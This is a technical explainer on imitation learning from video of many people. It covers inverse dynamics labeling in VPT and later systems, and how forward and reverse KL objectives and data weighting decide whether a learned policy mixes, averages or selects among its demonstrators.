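# What a policy trained on video of many different people imitates

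## How a policy is learned from video of many people

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from recordings of people, who are called demonstrators. The program learns a policy, a rule that takes in the current situation (say, the image on a computer screen) and assigns a probability to each available action, such as pressing a key or moving the mouse. In current work, the policy is a neural network.

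The plainest form of imitation learning is behavior cloning, which dates from the 1980s and treats acting as a prediction problem. During training the network receives a situation from the recordings and gives a probability to each possible action. The training procedure then adjusts the network so that the action the demonstrator really took becomes more probable. Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, write the aim as finding the policy π that minimizes

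$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_i\mid s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is a recorded situation, $a_i$ is the action the demonstrator took in it, and $N$ is the number of such pairs. An action to which the network gave probability one half costs 0.69, and an action to which it gave one chance in a hundred costs 4.6. Playing well earns nothing. A clumsy move that the network expected costs less than a brilliant one that it did not.

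The formula also has no term for who was acting. Morin and colleagues assume that all the pairs come from a single expert, but video from the internet breaks that assumption because it shows many people of every skill level doing different things. Researchers use the term "behavior prior" for a network that has learned from a broad collection like this and has not yet been tuned for a particular task. How a behavior prior acts must depend somehow on the people in the recordings, but it is much less clear which of them it acts like.

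### Getting actions out of video

Behavior cloning requires a record of the demonstrator's actions, which video mostly lacks. Online platforms for chess, Go and StarCraft record every move. A video of someone playing Minecraft, a game of gathering and building in a world of blocks, shows trees coming down and menus opening but not which keys the player pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) recovered these key presses on a large scale. Newer systems have long surpassed theirs, but the paper describes its data in unusual detail, and the method has changed little since.

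The team began by paying people $20 an hour to play Minecraft. The advertisement, on the freelancing site Upwork, said that applicants needed no experience with the game. A modified copy of the game recorded the screen together with each keypress and mouse movement. The first instruction was to "play the survival mode of Minecraft like you normally would." In survival mode, players start with nothing and must gather or make whatever they need. Later the team asked for particular tasks, such as collecting as much wood as possible.

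Baker and colleagues trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers which action a player took between video frames, on 1,962 hours of these recordings. It receives 128 frames at a time, a little over six seconds of play. Its task is far easier than a policy's because it receives frames from after the action as well as before. If the inventory window opens in the next frame, the player pressed the inventory key. A policy has to assign a probability to that keypress beforehand, which means predicting what the player wants. On contractor recordings held back from training, the inverse dynamics model got 90.6% of keypresses right and accounted for 97% of the variance in mouse movement. It used labeled data roughly a hundred times more efficiently than behavior cloning did, and later tests suggested that 100 hours of contractor play would have been nearly enough. Morin and colleagues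 attribute the advantage to the rule linking a change on screen to an action, which tends to be simpler than the rule by which people choose actions and is often less random.

Labeling could in principle distort whose behavior the policy learns. Morin and colleagues prove that in the ideal case it does not. Let $v^*(s'\mid s)$ be how often situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$ in the video, and let $h^*(a\mid s,s')$ be the true probability that action $a$ produced that change. Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible $s'$ gives back the policy that generated the video:

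$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\sum_{s'}h^*(a\mid s,s')\,v^*(s'\mid s)$$

The proof needs unlimited data and a large enough network. It also needs the labeled recordings and the unlabeled video to come from the same behavior, and in VPT they came from different people. Bayes' rule shows where this matters:

$$h(a\mid s,s')=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)}{\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,b)}$$

Here π is the behavior of whoever supplied the labeled recordings, and $p$ is the mechanics of the game. If only one action could have caused the change, π cancels and any player's recordings will do. If several actions lead to the same picture (a player against a wall looks the same whether or not they are holding the forward key), the inverse dynamics model relies on the contractors' habits, which then influence the labels for everyone else's video. This influence is probably small in Minecraft, given the accuracy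 figures. However, *Pixels to Keys* (2026) reports that in experiments on the racing game Trackmania, overall accuracy can hide failures on keys that players seldom press.

### Who is in the data

Baker and colleagues found their videos by searching the web for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners", "minecraft survival longplay" and "minecraft survival for noobs". They dropped videos whose titles or descriptions mentioned things such as game consoles, multiplayer or timelapse, which left about 270,000 hours. They kept only the "clean" parts of these, about 70,000 hours.

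"Clean" meant that the video showed survival mode and that nothing covered the picture, such as a channel logo, a subscribe button or a webcam view of the player. Paid workers sorted 8,800 still images by these criteria, and a classifier trained on those images then selected clean stretches of video at least five seconds long. Nothing in the procedure measured how well anyone played, so a clip of a player falling into lava could still count as clean. The search phrases don't show how skilled the players were either, because they describe the intended audience, and the person in a video "for beginners" may be an expert going slowly.

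The inverse dynamics model labeled the clean video, and the team trained a policy of half a billion parameters on the result. For a clip of $T$ frames the loss was

$$\min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad a_t\sim p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t\mid o_1,\dots,o_T)$$

where $o_t$ is the frame at time $t$ and θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The two conditions differ on purpose. The label $a_t$ comes from a model that has seen the clip through to its end, while the policy must predict it from the frames up to $t$ (in practice, the last few seconds of them). Training made 30 passes over the data and took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

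Engineering choices also affect whom the policy imitates. Human players do nothing in 35% of frames, because they are waiting, thinking or away from the game. Early versions of the policy did nothing far more often, sometimes in more than 95% of frames, so Baker and colleagues removed the idle frames from the training data. As a result, the finished policy imitates people who never pause, unlike anyone in the videos.

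The other choice concerned keys, which the policy at first decided on separately. Baker and colleagues give an example in which half of all players in some situation move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop an item. A policy that treats the keys as independent can do no better than press each of the four with probability one half. It then produces one of the two human combinations only an eighth of the time, and otherwise presses nothing or a combination that neither group would use. The team saw a symptom of this, since the policy with separate keys often did nothing even though its training data no longer contained any idle frames. They switched to a design that chooses all the keys jointly, along with whether to move the mouse, and leaves only the direction and size of the mouse movement to a separate choice. The example is artificial, but it shows that the design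 of the output layer can make a policy act like none of its demonstrators, whatever they were like.

### What the policy did, and why the crafting gap is hard to read

Baker and colleagues ran the policy for 2,500 hour-long games with no training beyond prediction. It cut down trees, made planks, hunted animals, swam, raided village chests and climbed by jumping and placing blocks under itself. But it rarely made a crafting table, which unlocks most of the game's technology and takes a proficient player about 50 seconds to make. The policy averaged 0.19 tables per hour of play, or about one every five hours, while the contractors averaged 5.44 per hour.

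The figures don't show that the policy imitates bad players, because differences in skill, goals or style could each lower the table count. Skill is how reliably a person achieves what they are trying to achieve. A goal is the outcome they are after, such as a house, a diamond or a look around the next hill. Style is any difference in manner that changes neither the goal nor the success, such as how fast someone swings the camera. An unskilled player may fumble the menu and fail to make a table. A player who already has a base and has gone exploring doesn't need one. A tidy player may pick up the old table and carry it along, where another would make a new one at every stop.

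The better comparison would be with how many tables an hour the people in the web videos made, because the policy never trained on the contractors' play. Some contractors also had instructions to start a new world every half hour, and each new world calls for a new table. The rate depends on the network as well as on the people. A policy one seventh the size, trained on the same video for half as many passes, crafted more than the large one did before any tuning, and a short further round of training on narrower data raised the large policy's rate many times over.

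The team also tracked how well the policy predicted the contractors' actions during training, but the result is ambiguous. The policy's predictions for web players kept improving, while its loss on contractor play began to rise after seven passes through the training data. Baker and colleagues offer two explanations. The contractors may play differently from people who post videos, in which case the policy was coming to imitate the posters more closely. Or the contractors' recordings may look different because they came from the team's own copy of the game, which had different display settings.

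Baker and colleagues lean toward the visual explanation for their larger networks' behavior. Those networks predicted web play best and contractor play worst, but a few steps of training on a separate set of contractor recordings, made for a house-building task, reversed the ranking on contractor play. This is consistent with the networks quickly adjusting to a new look, but it doesn't rule out the other explanation. The house-building recordings came from the same recording software and the project's own contractors, so the extra training introduced the look and the players together. The researchers call their investigation inconclusive, which seems right.

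A side experiment shows more directly that the policy had learned differences in players' goals. About 17,000 hours of the video had captions, in which players often say what they are about to do. Baker and colleagues continued training a smaller version of the policy with the captions as an extra input. This version travelled much farther from its starting point when given the sentence "I'm going to explore", and collected more seeds when given "I'm going to collect seeds". The captions gave only weak control, however. For example, when the policy was asked for a wooden pickaxe but had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one, as most players would have.

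### Larger collections since VPT

The same method is now used at a much larger scale and outside games. FDM-1, which Standard Intelligence announced in February 2026, operates an ordinary computer with keyboard and mouse. According to the company's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, Standard Intelligence trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of contractor recordings, used it to label 11 million hours of screen video, and trained the policy on a portion of that. (The company calls this policy a "forward dynamics model", but the policy predicts the next action from earlier frames and actions, which is behavior cloning.) Labeling computer use requires a longer stretch of video than labeling Minecraft, because nobody can tell that a person copied some text until the text appears somewhere else, perhaps minutes later.

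Standard Intelligence also compared policies trained on the inferred labels with policies trained on the contractors' true labels. The policies trained on inferred labels were better at hitting targets and handling interfaces, but they improved more slowly on typing and verbal tests. The company attributes the slower improvement to labeling errors. Those errors may be the cause, but the two sets of policies also learned from different people, internet users in one case and contractors in the other. The announcement does not describe selecting demonstrators by skill.

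Other teams have applied the method to particular kinds of video. *VideoAgentTrek* used inverse dynamics to extract 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube computer tutorials. Training on these steps before the usual fine-tuning raised success on OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday computer tasks, from 9.3% to 15.8%. Tutorials are an unusual sample of human behavior, since the person on screen is demonstrating a task and presumably knows how to do it. *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) trained one inverse dynamics model across many games and used it to label more than 1,000 hours of YouTube play. The model can work out a player's mouse scale from the recording, which matters because the same camera turn could come from a small hand movement by one player and a large one by another.

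*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) reads players' actions off the screen instead of inferring them with inverse dynamics. Some players, originally those who race to finish games quickly, show a picture of their controller in a corner of the screen with the pressed buttons lit up. The team collected 71,000 hours of such video from 818 creators, covering more than 1,000 games, and trained a network to read the buttons off the picture. It read them correctly in 96% of frames on average. The team masked the controller before training the policy, because the policy would otherwise have learned to copy the buttons shown there.

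The NitroGen dataset is a clear case of mixed demonstrators. Magne and colleagues deliberately included both expert and casual players. They also note that players set their sensitivity differently and remap their buttons, so the same input can mean different things from one creator to the next. These settings are part of a player's style, and a policy that sees one frame at a time, as NitroGen does, has little information about which settings apply. The creators were not necessarily a broad group, since the raw video averages about 87 hours per creator. As with VPT, the team also cut idle play. It kept only stretches in which the player was pressing something at least half the time, which left 40,000 hours and reduced the share of data from players who stop to think.

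Recording willing players avoids the labeling problem but yields less data. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) released more than 8,300 hours of gameplay recorded with the players' true actions and trained a policy, Open-P2P, that they describe as competitive with human players in a variety of 3D games.

Imitation alone no longer gives the best game-playing results. *Player-1* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents on 300 Minecraft tasks. NitroGen completed none of them, but it takes no instructions, so it could not be told what each task was. Open-P2P completed 0.29%. The two Player-1 models completed 11% and 23% after imitating a small set of curated human play, and 38% and 41% after reinforcement learning (practice with a score) in sixteen artificial games. In agents like these, the behavior prior is a starting point,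 and later training can move them away from what their demonstrators did.

A policy can also be learned from video with very few action labels if a network learns its own codes for actions. In the general scheme that the survey *From Video to Control* (2026) describes, an encoder looks at two moments of a video and compresses the change between them into a short code, called the latent action. A second network receives the earlier moment and the code and must reconstruct the later moment. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) explains that keeping the code small prevents the encoder from passing the whole later picture through and pushes it to keep the changes that matter for control. A policy can then learn to predict the code from the present picture, and a small amount of labeled data links the codes to real key presses or motor commands. However, *Reconstructing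 Is Not Acting* (2026) points out that the training objective never specifies which changes belong in the code, so the code may include the motion of a passing car or a shaking camera along with the movement of a hand.

Recent robot systems also predict the video itself. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWAM*, describe world-action models, which couple prediction of the future with control of a robot. For one such model, *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), Black Forest Labs pretrained a network on a large collection of mostly video and then adapted it to produce actions. The question of whom the system imitates still applies, at least to the simplest design, in which a video model predicts the next frame and an inverse dynamics model works out the action that would lead there. Although the video stage involves no imitation of actions, predicting what happens next in a video of a person includes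 predicting what that person will do. Morin and colleagues prove that with unlimited video and a large enough network, this design yields the same policy as labeling the video and cloning it.

### Three possible answers

Suppose the recordings show $K$ demonstrators with policies $\pi_1$ to $\pi_K$. A policy trained on all the recordings might follow the same $\pi_k$ in every episode. It might act as if it picked a demonstrator at random at the start of each episode and followed that one to the end. Or it might be a composite, whose behavior over an episode matches no single $\pi_k$. A composite could take its opening from one demonstrator and its next step from another, or press a combination of keys that no demonstrator pressed.

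Averages make it hard to tell whether a policy plays well occasionally or poorly all the time. A policy that plays like a VPT contractor in one hour out of 29 and crafts nothing in the other 28 averages 0.19 tables an hour. So does a policy that plays every hour like the same weak beginner and makes a table in about one hour out of five.

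## Mixture, average or single mode: what the training objective asks for

In a hypothetical set of recordings, many drivers pass an obstacle in the middle of a road. Half pass it on the left, with steering values near −1, and half on the right, with values near +1. Within each half, the values follow a Gaussian (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.25. Hardly any driver chose a value near 0, which would mean hitting the obstacle. The recordings therefore contain two modes, or separate clusters of probable actions. A policy trained on them might keep to one mode, divide its choices between the two as the drivers did, or steer near 0, the average of the drivers' values, and hit the obstacle. The outcome depends on how the training objective scores a mismatch between the policy and the drivers, and on which distributions the policy can produce.

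### Forward and reverse KL

The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over actions it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The KL divergence $D(p\|q)$ is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ agree everywhere and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. Swapping $p$ and $q$ can change the value. If $p$ is the pooled behavior of the demonstrators and $q$ is the policy, $D(p\|q)$ is the forward KL and $D(q\|p)$ is the reverse KL.

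Behavior cloning minimizes the forward KL, as splitting the logarithm shows:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a)$$

The first sum depends only on the recordings, so training cannot change it. The second, including its minus sign, is the average of $-\log q(a)$ over the actions people took, which is the behavior-cloning loss. Lowering this loss therefore lowers the forward KL by the same amount.

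The same holds for whole episodes if the pooled demonstrators count as one policy $\pi^*$. An episode's probability is a product of the actor's choices and the world's responses. The world responds in the same way to everyone, so its part cancels in the ratio, which leaves

$$D(P^{*}\,\|\,P^{\pi})=\mathbb{E}_{P^{*}}\Big[\sum_t D\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $P^*$ and $P^\pi$ are the distributions of episodes that the demonstrators and the policy produce. The average runs over situations that the demonstrators reached, so recordings are all that training needs. The reverse KL averages over situations that the policy reaches, which makes it much more expensive to use.

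The two directions of the KL divergence penalize different mistakes because they weight the discrepancy differently (Zhang, Li and colleagues, *f-GAIL*, 2020). The forward KL weights it by the demonstrators' probabilities. The penalty is large if the policy almost never takes an action they often take, and infinite if the policy gives that action probability zero. An action they never take has weight zero, so the policy is penalized for it only indirectly, because it has less probability left for the other actions. Minimizing the forward KL therefore spreads the policy over everything the demonstrators did, which is called mode covering. The reverse KL weights the discrepancy by the policy's own probabilities. Actions the policy never takes drop out of the sum, but giving any probability to an action that no demonstrator would take makes the penalty infinite. A policy that cannot match everything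 the demonstrators did therefore concentrates on a region where their actions were common, which is called mode seeking.

### Steering past the obstacle

Suppose first that the learner can produce only a single Gaussian with the drivers' own width of 0.25, and that training can move only its center $m$. The forward KL then works out to

$$D(p\,\|\,q)\approx\frac{1+m^2}{2(0.25)^2}-\log 2=8(1+m^2)-0.69$$

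This is smallest at $m=0$, so the best such learner steers toward the obstacle. Its steering values fall between −0.5 and 0.5 95% of the time, a range that contains only about 2% of the drivers' values.

The reverse KL favors the opposite choice. If the learner centers on +1, the drivers' density where it steers is about half its own, because half the drivers went the other way, so the log of the ratio is about log 2, or 0.69, wherever it steers. If the learner centers on 0, most of its choices are about four standard deviations from either group, where the drivers' density is very low, so the reverse KL is much larger.

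| What the learner does | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One peak at 0, width 0.25 | 7.3 | 5.4 |
| One peak at +1, width 0.25 | 15.3 | 0.7 |
| One peak at 0, width 1.03 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Two peaks at −1 and +1, width 0.25, half the probability each | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, training can also adjust the width. The forward KL drops by a factor of ten because the learner spreads its choices over the whole road, but 37% of them still land between −0.5 and 0.5.

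With two peaks the conflict disappears, because the learner can match the drivers exactly. Only an exact match brings the forward KL to zero, and the same is true of the reverse KL. If 70% of the drivers had gone left, minimizing either one would put 70% of the probability on the left peak. The choice of direction matters only when an exact match is impossible, because the two directions rank imperfect fits differently.

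### Does behavior cloning interpolate?

Training with the forward KL leads the policy into an obstacle only when the policy class, the set of distributions the network can produce, is too simple for the data. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) starts from a similar example, a racing driver who passes an obstacle on either side. The paper says the cloned policy "interpolates between the modes and drives into the obstacle", and its abstract attributes such failures to the choice of loss function. The learner in that example is a Gaussian with fixed variance, as the paper mentions in a parenthesis. In the table, a two-peaked learner trained with the same loss does not crash.

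Their first experiment has the same feature. The expert chooses among three actions, picking *a* and *b* equally often and never *c*. The class contains just three policies. One always picks *a*, one always picks *b*, and the third picks *a* and *b* with a small probability ε each and otherwise *c*. The forward KL is infinite for the first two, because each omits an action the expert takes, so minimizing it selects the third. If ε is 0.1, that policy picks *c* 80% of the time, though the expert never does. Minimizing the reverse KL selects one of the first two. The class excludes the policy that picks *a* and *b* half the time each, which would have minimized both divergences. Ke and colleagues do say that the policy class may make a perfect match impossible, and they present their argument as one about how to fail safely when it does. The argument is sound for that case, but it doesn't show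 that behavior cloning in general averages people.

The simple class is still common. The negative logarithm of a fixed-width Gaussian is the squared distance from its center plus a constant, so any network that outputs one number and trains on squared error is the learner in the table's first two rows. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that squared error favors the mean of conflicting demonstrations, while absolute error favors the median, separately for each number in the output. The median can fail too. If three drivers each brake once, at three different moments, the mean of their actions is to brake at a third of the force at each of those moments, and the median is never to brake.

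### Policies that can represent several modes

Discrete tokens are the simplest remedy. The designer cuts the steering range into bins and the network gives each bin its own probability, as a language model does for words. The bins around −1 and +1 can then be likely while those around 0 stay near zero, and the forward KL recovers the drivers' mixture to within the width of a bin. If an action has several parts, the network can choose them one after another, each given the ones before:

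$$q(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_N\mid s)=\prod_{j=1}^{N}q(\alpha_j\mid\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{j-1},s)$$

Predicting an action one token at a time keeps combinations together, which VPT's early policy could not do because it treated each key separately. It also takes time, because each token can be predicted only after the previous one, and the bins limit precision.

Diffusion and flow matching keep the actions continuous. Both start from random noise and turn it into an action over several steps. In flow matching, training draws a noise value $a_0$ and a recorded action $a_1$, picks a point between them, $a_\tau=(1-\tau)a_0+\tau a_1$, and teaches the network to predict the direction $a_1-a_0$ from that point. At run time the policy draws fresh noise and follows the predicted directions. The training loss is again a squared error, so the predicted direction is an average, as *MARS Policy* (Jia, An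 and colleagues, 2026) notes. The modes survive because the starting point is random. Points slightly to the left lie mostly on paths to recorded actions on the left, so the average direction there points left, and each step moves the action further left. In a navigation task with four routes, Jia and colleagues found that flow matching recovered the variety of the expert's paths. A deterministic policy that started from the robot's recent actions instead of noise tended to collapse to one route, and sometimes hit obstacles because it averaged between routes.

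A flexible policy class can still produce actions between the modes. The output of a flow-matching network changes continuously with the starting noise, so if some starting points lead to the left and others to the right, a few between them must lead to the middle. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) documents this kind of error in diffusion models, which produced samples that fell between neighboring modes and did not appear in the training data. The errors were rarer with more data and when the modes were farther apart. Token policies have a similar flaw because their output layer gives every bin some probability.

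The forward KL does little to remove such leaks. If a policy copies the mixture perfectly except for a share ε of its choices, which go to actions no demonstrator takes, the penalty is $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$, or about 0.01 nats for a leak of 1%. Over 100 independent decisions, a 1% leak produces at least one such action 63% of the time, and at VPT's frame rate 100 decisions take five seconds. Sampling at a low temperature suppresses these actions, among its other effects. So a well-trained policy with several modes can still do things that none of its demonstrators did, but it does so occasionally, whereas the single Gaussian averages their actions consistently.

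### When the data show each situation once

The argument so far assumes that the training data contain both choices at the same obstacle, but in practice nearly every frame is unique. A network can therefore fit the recordings either by learning that people sometimes go left and sometimes right at similar obstacles, or by memorizing which way the person went in each frame.

Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, tested which of these happens. They built an artificial task with 16-dimensional observations and four separate ranges of equally valid actions. They then trained diffusion policies on three datasets of 1,000 examples: 1,000 observations with one action each, 100 with ten actions each, and ten with 100 actions each. With one action per observation, the policy repeated the recorded action,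 and all its valid choices fell in a single mode. Drawing 100 samples instead of ten hardly helped it find the others. With 100 actions per observation, the policy spread its choices evenly over the four modes. The share of invalid actions was similar in all three cases, so the first policy had collapsed to one mode rather than averaged across them.

Video gives only one action per observation, because nobody can return a YouTube player to the same frame and record a second choice. More data can make up for this. When Chew Chia and colleagues raised the total to 100,000 examples, the policy trained on one action per observation matched the others. VPT's 70,000 hours of video contain roughly five billion frames, and many show players in much the same position, such as facing a tree with empty hands. The policy probably learned a real mixture of actions for common situations, but for rare ones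 a policy may learn little more than what one person did once.

Robot datasets are much smaller, and their policies look closer to memorization. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow matching with plain regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network for both. It confirmed that on data with two distinct modes, flow matching learns both while regression predicts a point between them. On most of the benchmarks, however, the two performed about equally. The team then replaced the flow policy's sampled action with the mean of 64 samples, which should sharply reduce success if the samples came from separate modes. Success fell only from 80% to 76% on a tool-hanging task and from 97% to 95% on a pushing task.

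In a simulated kitchen where the demonstrators did the chores in different orders, however, the regression policy produced about as many different orders as the flow policy. The regression policy has no randomness of its own, so small differences in its input must have determined which order it followed. A policy that always produces the same output for the same image can therefore still imitate different people in different episodes, depending on details unrelated to either person. Because benchmarks measure success, equal scores are weak evidence about whom a policy resembles.

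### The case for reverse KL

Ke and colleagues argue that in many tasks imitating any one of the demonstrated ways is enough. A policy that always turns left is at least predictable, and people have shown that turning left works. The reverse KL also penalizes heavily the stray actions between modes that the forward KL almost ignores. The difficulty is computing it. For whole episodes it is

$$D(P^{\pi}\,\|\,P^{*})=\mathbb{E}_{P^{\pi}}\Big[\sum_t D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

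The average is now over the policy's own episodes, so training requires running the policy. This is easy in Minecraft, slow with a robot, and risky on a computer with live accounts. The formula also needs $\pi^*(a\mid s)$, the probability that a demonstrator would have done what the policy just did. Recordings show which actions people took, but not how likely they were to take others.

One way to get the missing information is to query an expert who can judge any situation the policy gets into, but the people in web videos are not available for questions. The other way is to estimate the ratio between the two distributions. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), introduced in 2016, trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the demonstrators' situations and actions from the policy's, and rewards the policy when the discriminator classifies its behavior as the demonstrators'.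 In theory this minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. Ke and colleagues treat all these measures as f-divergences. An f-divergence takes the ratio $u$ of the demonstrators' probability to the policy's, applies a convex function $f$ to it, and averages the result over the policy's situations and actions. Choosing $f(u)=u\log u$ gives the forward KL and $f(u)=-\log u$ the reverse, so a GAIL-like method can in principle minimize either.

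Estimating the ratio is hard. Arenz and Neumann (2020) write in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* that the estimate is weakest in regions that neither the policy nor the expert has visited, and that it goes out of date whenever the policy changes much. They derive a reverse-KL method with stronger guarantees and a version that learns from recordings alone, but both rely on an estimated ratio. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can grow without bound for the reverse KL, and that estimating it may take exponentially many samples.

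The experimental support for reverse KL is weaker than the argument for it. Ke and colleagues demonstrated mode seeking in the three-action problem and on a grid of nine squares, but the demonstrations for their larger simulated robots came from a single trained policy, which had only one mode. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) tested whether GAIL-like methods succeed because they seek modes or because they match the situations the expert visits as well as the expert's choices. They compared behavior cloning with AIRL, which minimizes the reverse KL over situations and actions together, and with a new method, FAIRL, which minimizes the forward KL over the same pairs. Given four demonstrations of a simulated four-legged robot, behavior cloning scored 82, AIRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607. The improvement came from matching the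 visited situations, not from the direction of the KL. Their demonstrations also came from a single trained policy, so, as they say, the experiment neither supports nor refutes the value of mode seeking. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to learn the divergence instead of choosing a direction, and outperformed fixed choices on six control tasks, again with a single expert policy.

Recent interest in reverse KL comes mainly from distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher network. The teacher can provide its probability for any action, which reverse KL requires. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) analyzes the statistical advantage of seeing the teacher's full probabilities over seeing only its actions, which are all that video of people shows. For language models, *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) reports that reverse KL gives better average scores at first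 but reduces variety. In one comparison on mathematics problems, the reverse-KL student began reinforcement learning at about 45% correct and fell to 36%, while the forward-KL student began at about 40% and rose to 45%. If the same holds for acting, it is a reason not to use reverse KL for a behavior prior, which serves mainly as a starting point for later training, because that training would have to rediscover any behavior the prior had dropped.

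In some robot policies, the distinction between forward and reverse KL nearly vanishes. *VLA-MOPD* (2026), which merges several robot policies into one, starts from a reverse KL between the small steps by which student and teacher turn noise into an action. Both steps are Gaussians of equal width, so the KL reduces to a squared distance between their means, which is the same in both directions. The objective remains "reverse" only in that it compares student and teacher at points the student reaches.

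### Whom the reverse KL drops

Suppose the groups never overlap and the policy can imitate only one of them. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generators, proves that a learner that copies group $j$ perfectly has a reverse KL of $-\log w_j$, where $w_j$ is the group's share of the data. Minimizing reverse KL therefore selects the largest group. With 70% of the data on the left and 30% on the right, the reverse KL is 0.36 nats for going left and 1.20 for going right. Collapsing to one group thus carries a penalty, though a small one if the group is large. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on tuning diffusion models, states that a policy can collapse to one mode without penalty, but this is true only of the individual terms for the modes it left out, not of the total.

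If the learner copies the group imperfectly, the misfit adds to the cost:

$$D(q_j\,\|\,p)=D(q_j\,\|\,p_j)-\log w_j$$

The reverse KL can therefore select a smaller group if that group is easier to imitate. With a 70 to 30 split, the logarithms of the two groups' shares differ by 0.85 nats. Suppose the majority are experts, whose play is hard for the network to represent, and the minority are beginners. If the network fits the experts worse than the beginners by more than 0.85 nats, the reverse KL selects the beginners. The selection can also depend on chance, because training samples from the policy itself. A policy that starts out close to one group's behavior may never sample the other's, even when its policy class could represent both.

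The forward KL protects minorities in theory, since it is infinite if the policy leaves one out entirely, but it protects them only weakly against near-omission. Suppose 1% of the data comes from players with an unusual technique, and the policy uses that technique a hundred times less often than it appears in the data. The forward KL is then only 0.036 nats. *TMPO* cites Pinsker's inequality, a general bound under which a forward KL of δ keeps every mode within $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ of its proper share. For 0.036 nats that is 13 percentage points, which is too loose to protect a group of 1%.

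### The weights count frames, not people

All these shares are shares of the recorded frames. If $n_k(s)$ is the number of frames in which demonstrator $k$ was in situation $s$, the policy that minimizes the behavior-cloning loss, given enough data and a flexible enough class, is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_k w_k(s)\,\pi_k(a\mid s),\qquad w_k(s)=\frac{n_k(s)}{\sum_j n_j(s)}$$

This is a mixture within each situation, and by itself it does not require a policy that went left at one obstacle to keep imitating the same driver at the next.

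If a collection has 2,100 hours of video from one streamer and ten hours from each of 90 other people, the streamer supplies 70% of the data. Suppose the streamer passes obstacles on the left and everyone else passes on the right. A flexible policy then goes left 70% of the time. The fixed-width Gaussian centers on −0.4, and a single-peaked policy trained with reverse KL always goes left, even though 99% of the people go right. To count everyone equally, training would have to weight each frame from the other 90 people 210 times as heavily as a frame from the streamer.

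The weights also vary by situation, and people who spend longer in a situation get more weight there. A beginner who spends 40 seconds in the crafting menu contributes four times as many frames there as an expert who spends ten, so the policy learns more from the beginner in that menu. Deleting idle frames, as Baker and colleagues did for VPT, changes the weights again.

Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, study such imbalances between behaviors rather than between people. They assume that each behavior belongs to its own region of situations and first analyze a one-parameter policy whose average action is θ times the situation $s$. If behavior $i$ has parameter $\theta_i$ and makes up a share $\rho_i$ of the data, behavior cloning learns

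$$\theta=\sum_i\rho_i\theta_i$$

This averaging also happens because the model class is too simple. A single parameter has to serve every region, whereas a network that can tell the regions apart does not have to average over them. The result for networks is weaker. If training ends with an average divergence $L$, the divergence on behavior $i$ alone can be as high as $L/\rho_i$, where $\rho_i$ is that behavior's share of the data. An average of 0.01 nats therefore guarantees a divergence of at most 0.014 nats for a behavior with 70% of the data, but allows up to 1 nat for one with 1%. This is a worst-case bound, so the policy may well imitate the rare behavior accurately.

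Their experiments suggest that often it doesn't. A simulated robot arm learned to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table, using 63 demonstrations by a trained policy. When the team cut one position from 21 demonstrations to nine and raised the others to 27, success at that position fell significantly, whichever position it was. A second task, opening a drawer or moving a slider, gave the same result. The cut reduced both the number of examples and their share, so this comparison doesn't show which mattered. In a further test, the team repeated the rare demonstrations until the shares were equal, and success generally matched that from training on the balanced dataset. The exception was the right side of the table, where a switch often blocked the arm and repeating a few examples was no substitute for having more. By the same logic, counting ten hours of someone's play 210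 times over would raise that person's influence without showing how they act in situations they never faced.

Automatic reweighting can also give more weight to the wrong people's demonstrations. Parekh and colleagues tested Remix, an existing method that gives more weight to data on which the policy does worse than a reference policy. On a block-picking dataset in which a third of the demonstrations were poor, Remix gave the poor ones 53% of the weight, and success fell. Their own method first estimates the lowest loss the network can reach on each kind of data, then measures progress against that. It gave the poor demonstrations only 6% of the weight. The policy then picked up the block significantly more often than with Remix for two of the three positions. For the drawer and slider, the differences between methods were not significant.

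## Inferring who is acting from what has happened so far

A policy given only the present situation has to choose a side at each obstacle in the proportions found across all the drivers. A history-conditioned policy is also given earlier observations or actions, which provide information about who is driving. If the car has passed three obstacles on the left, the driver is probably one of those who pass on the left.

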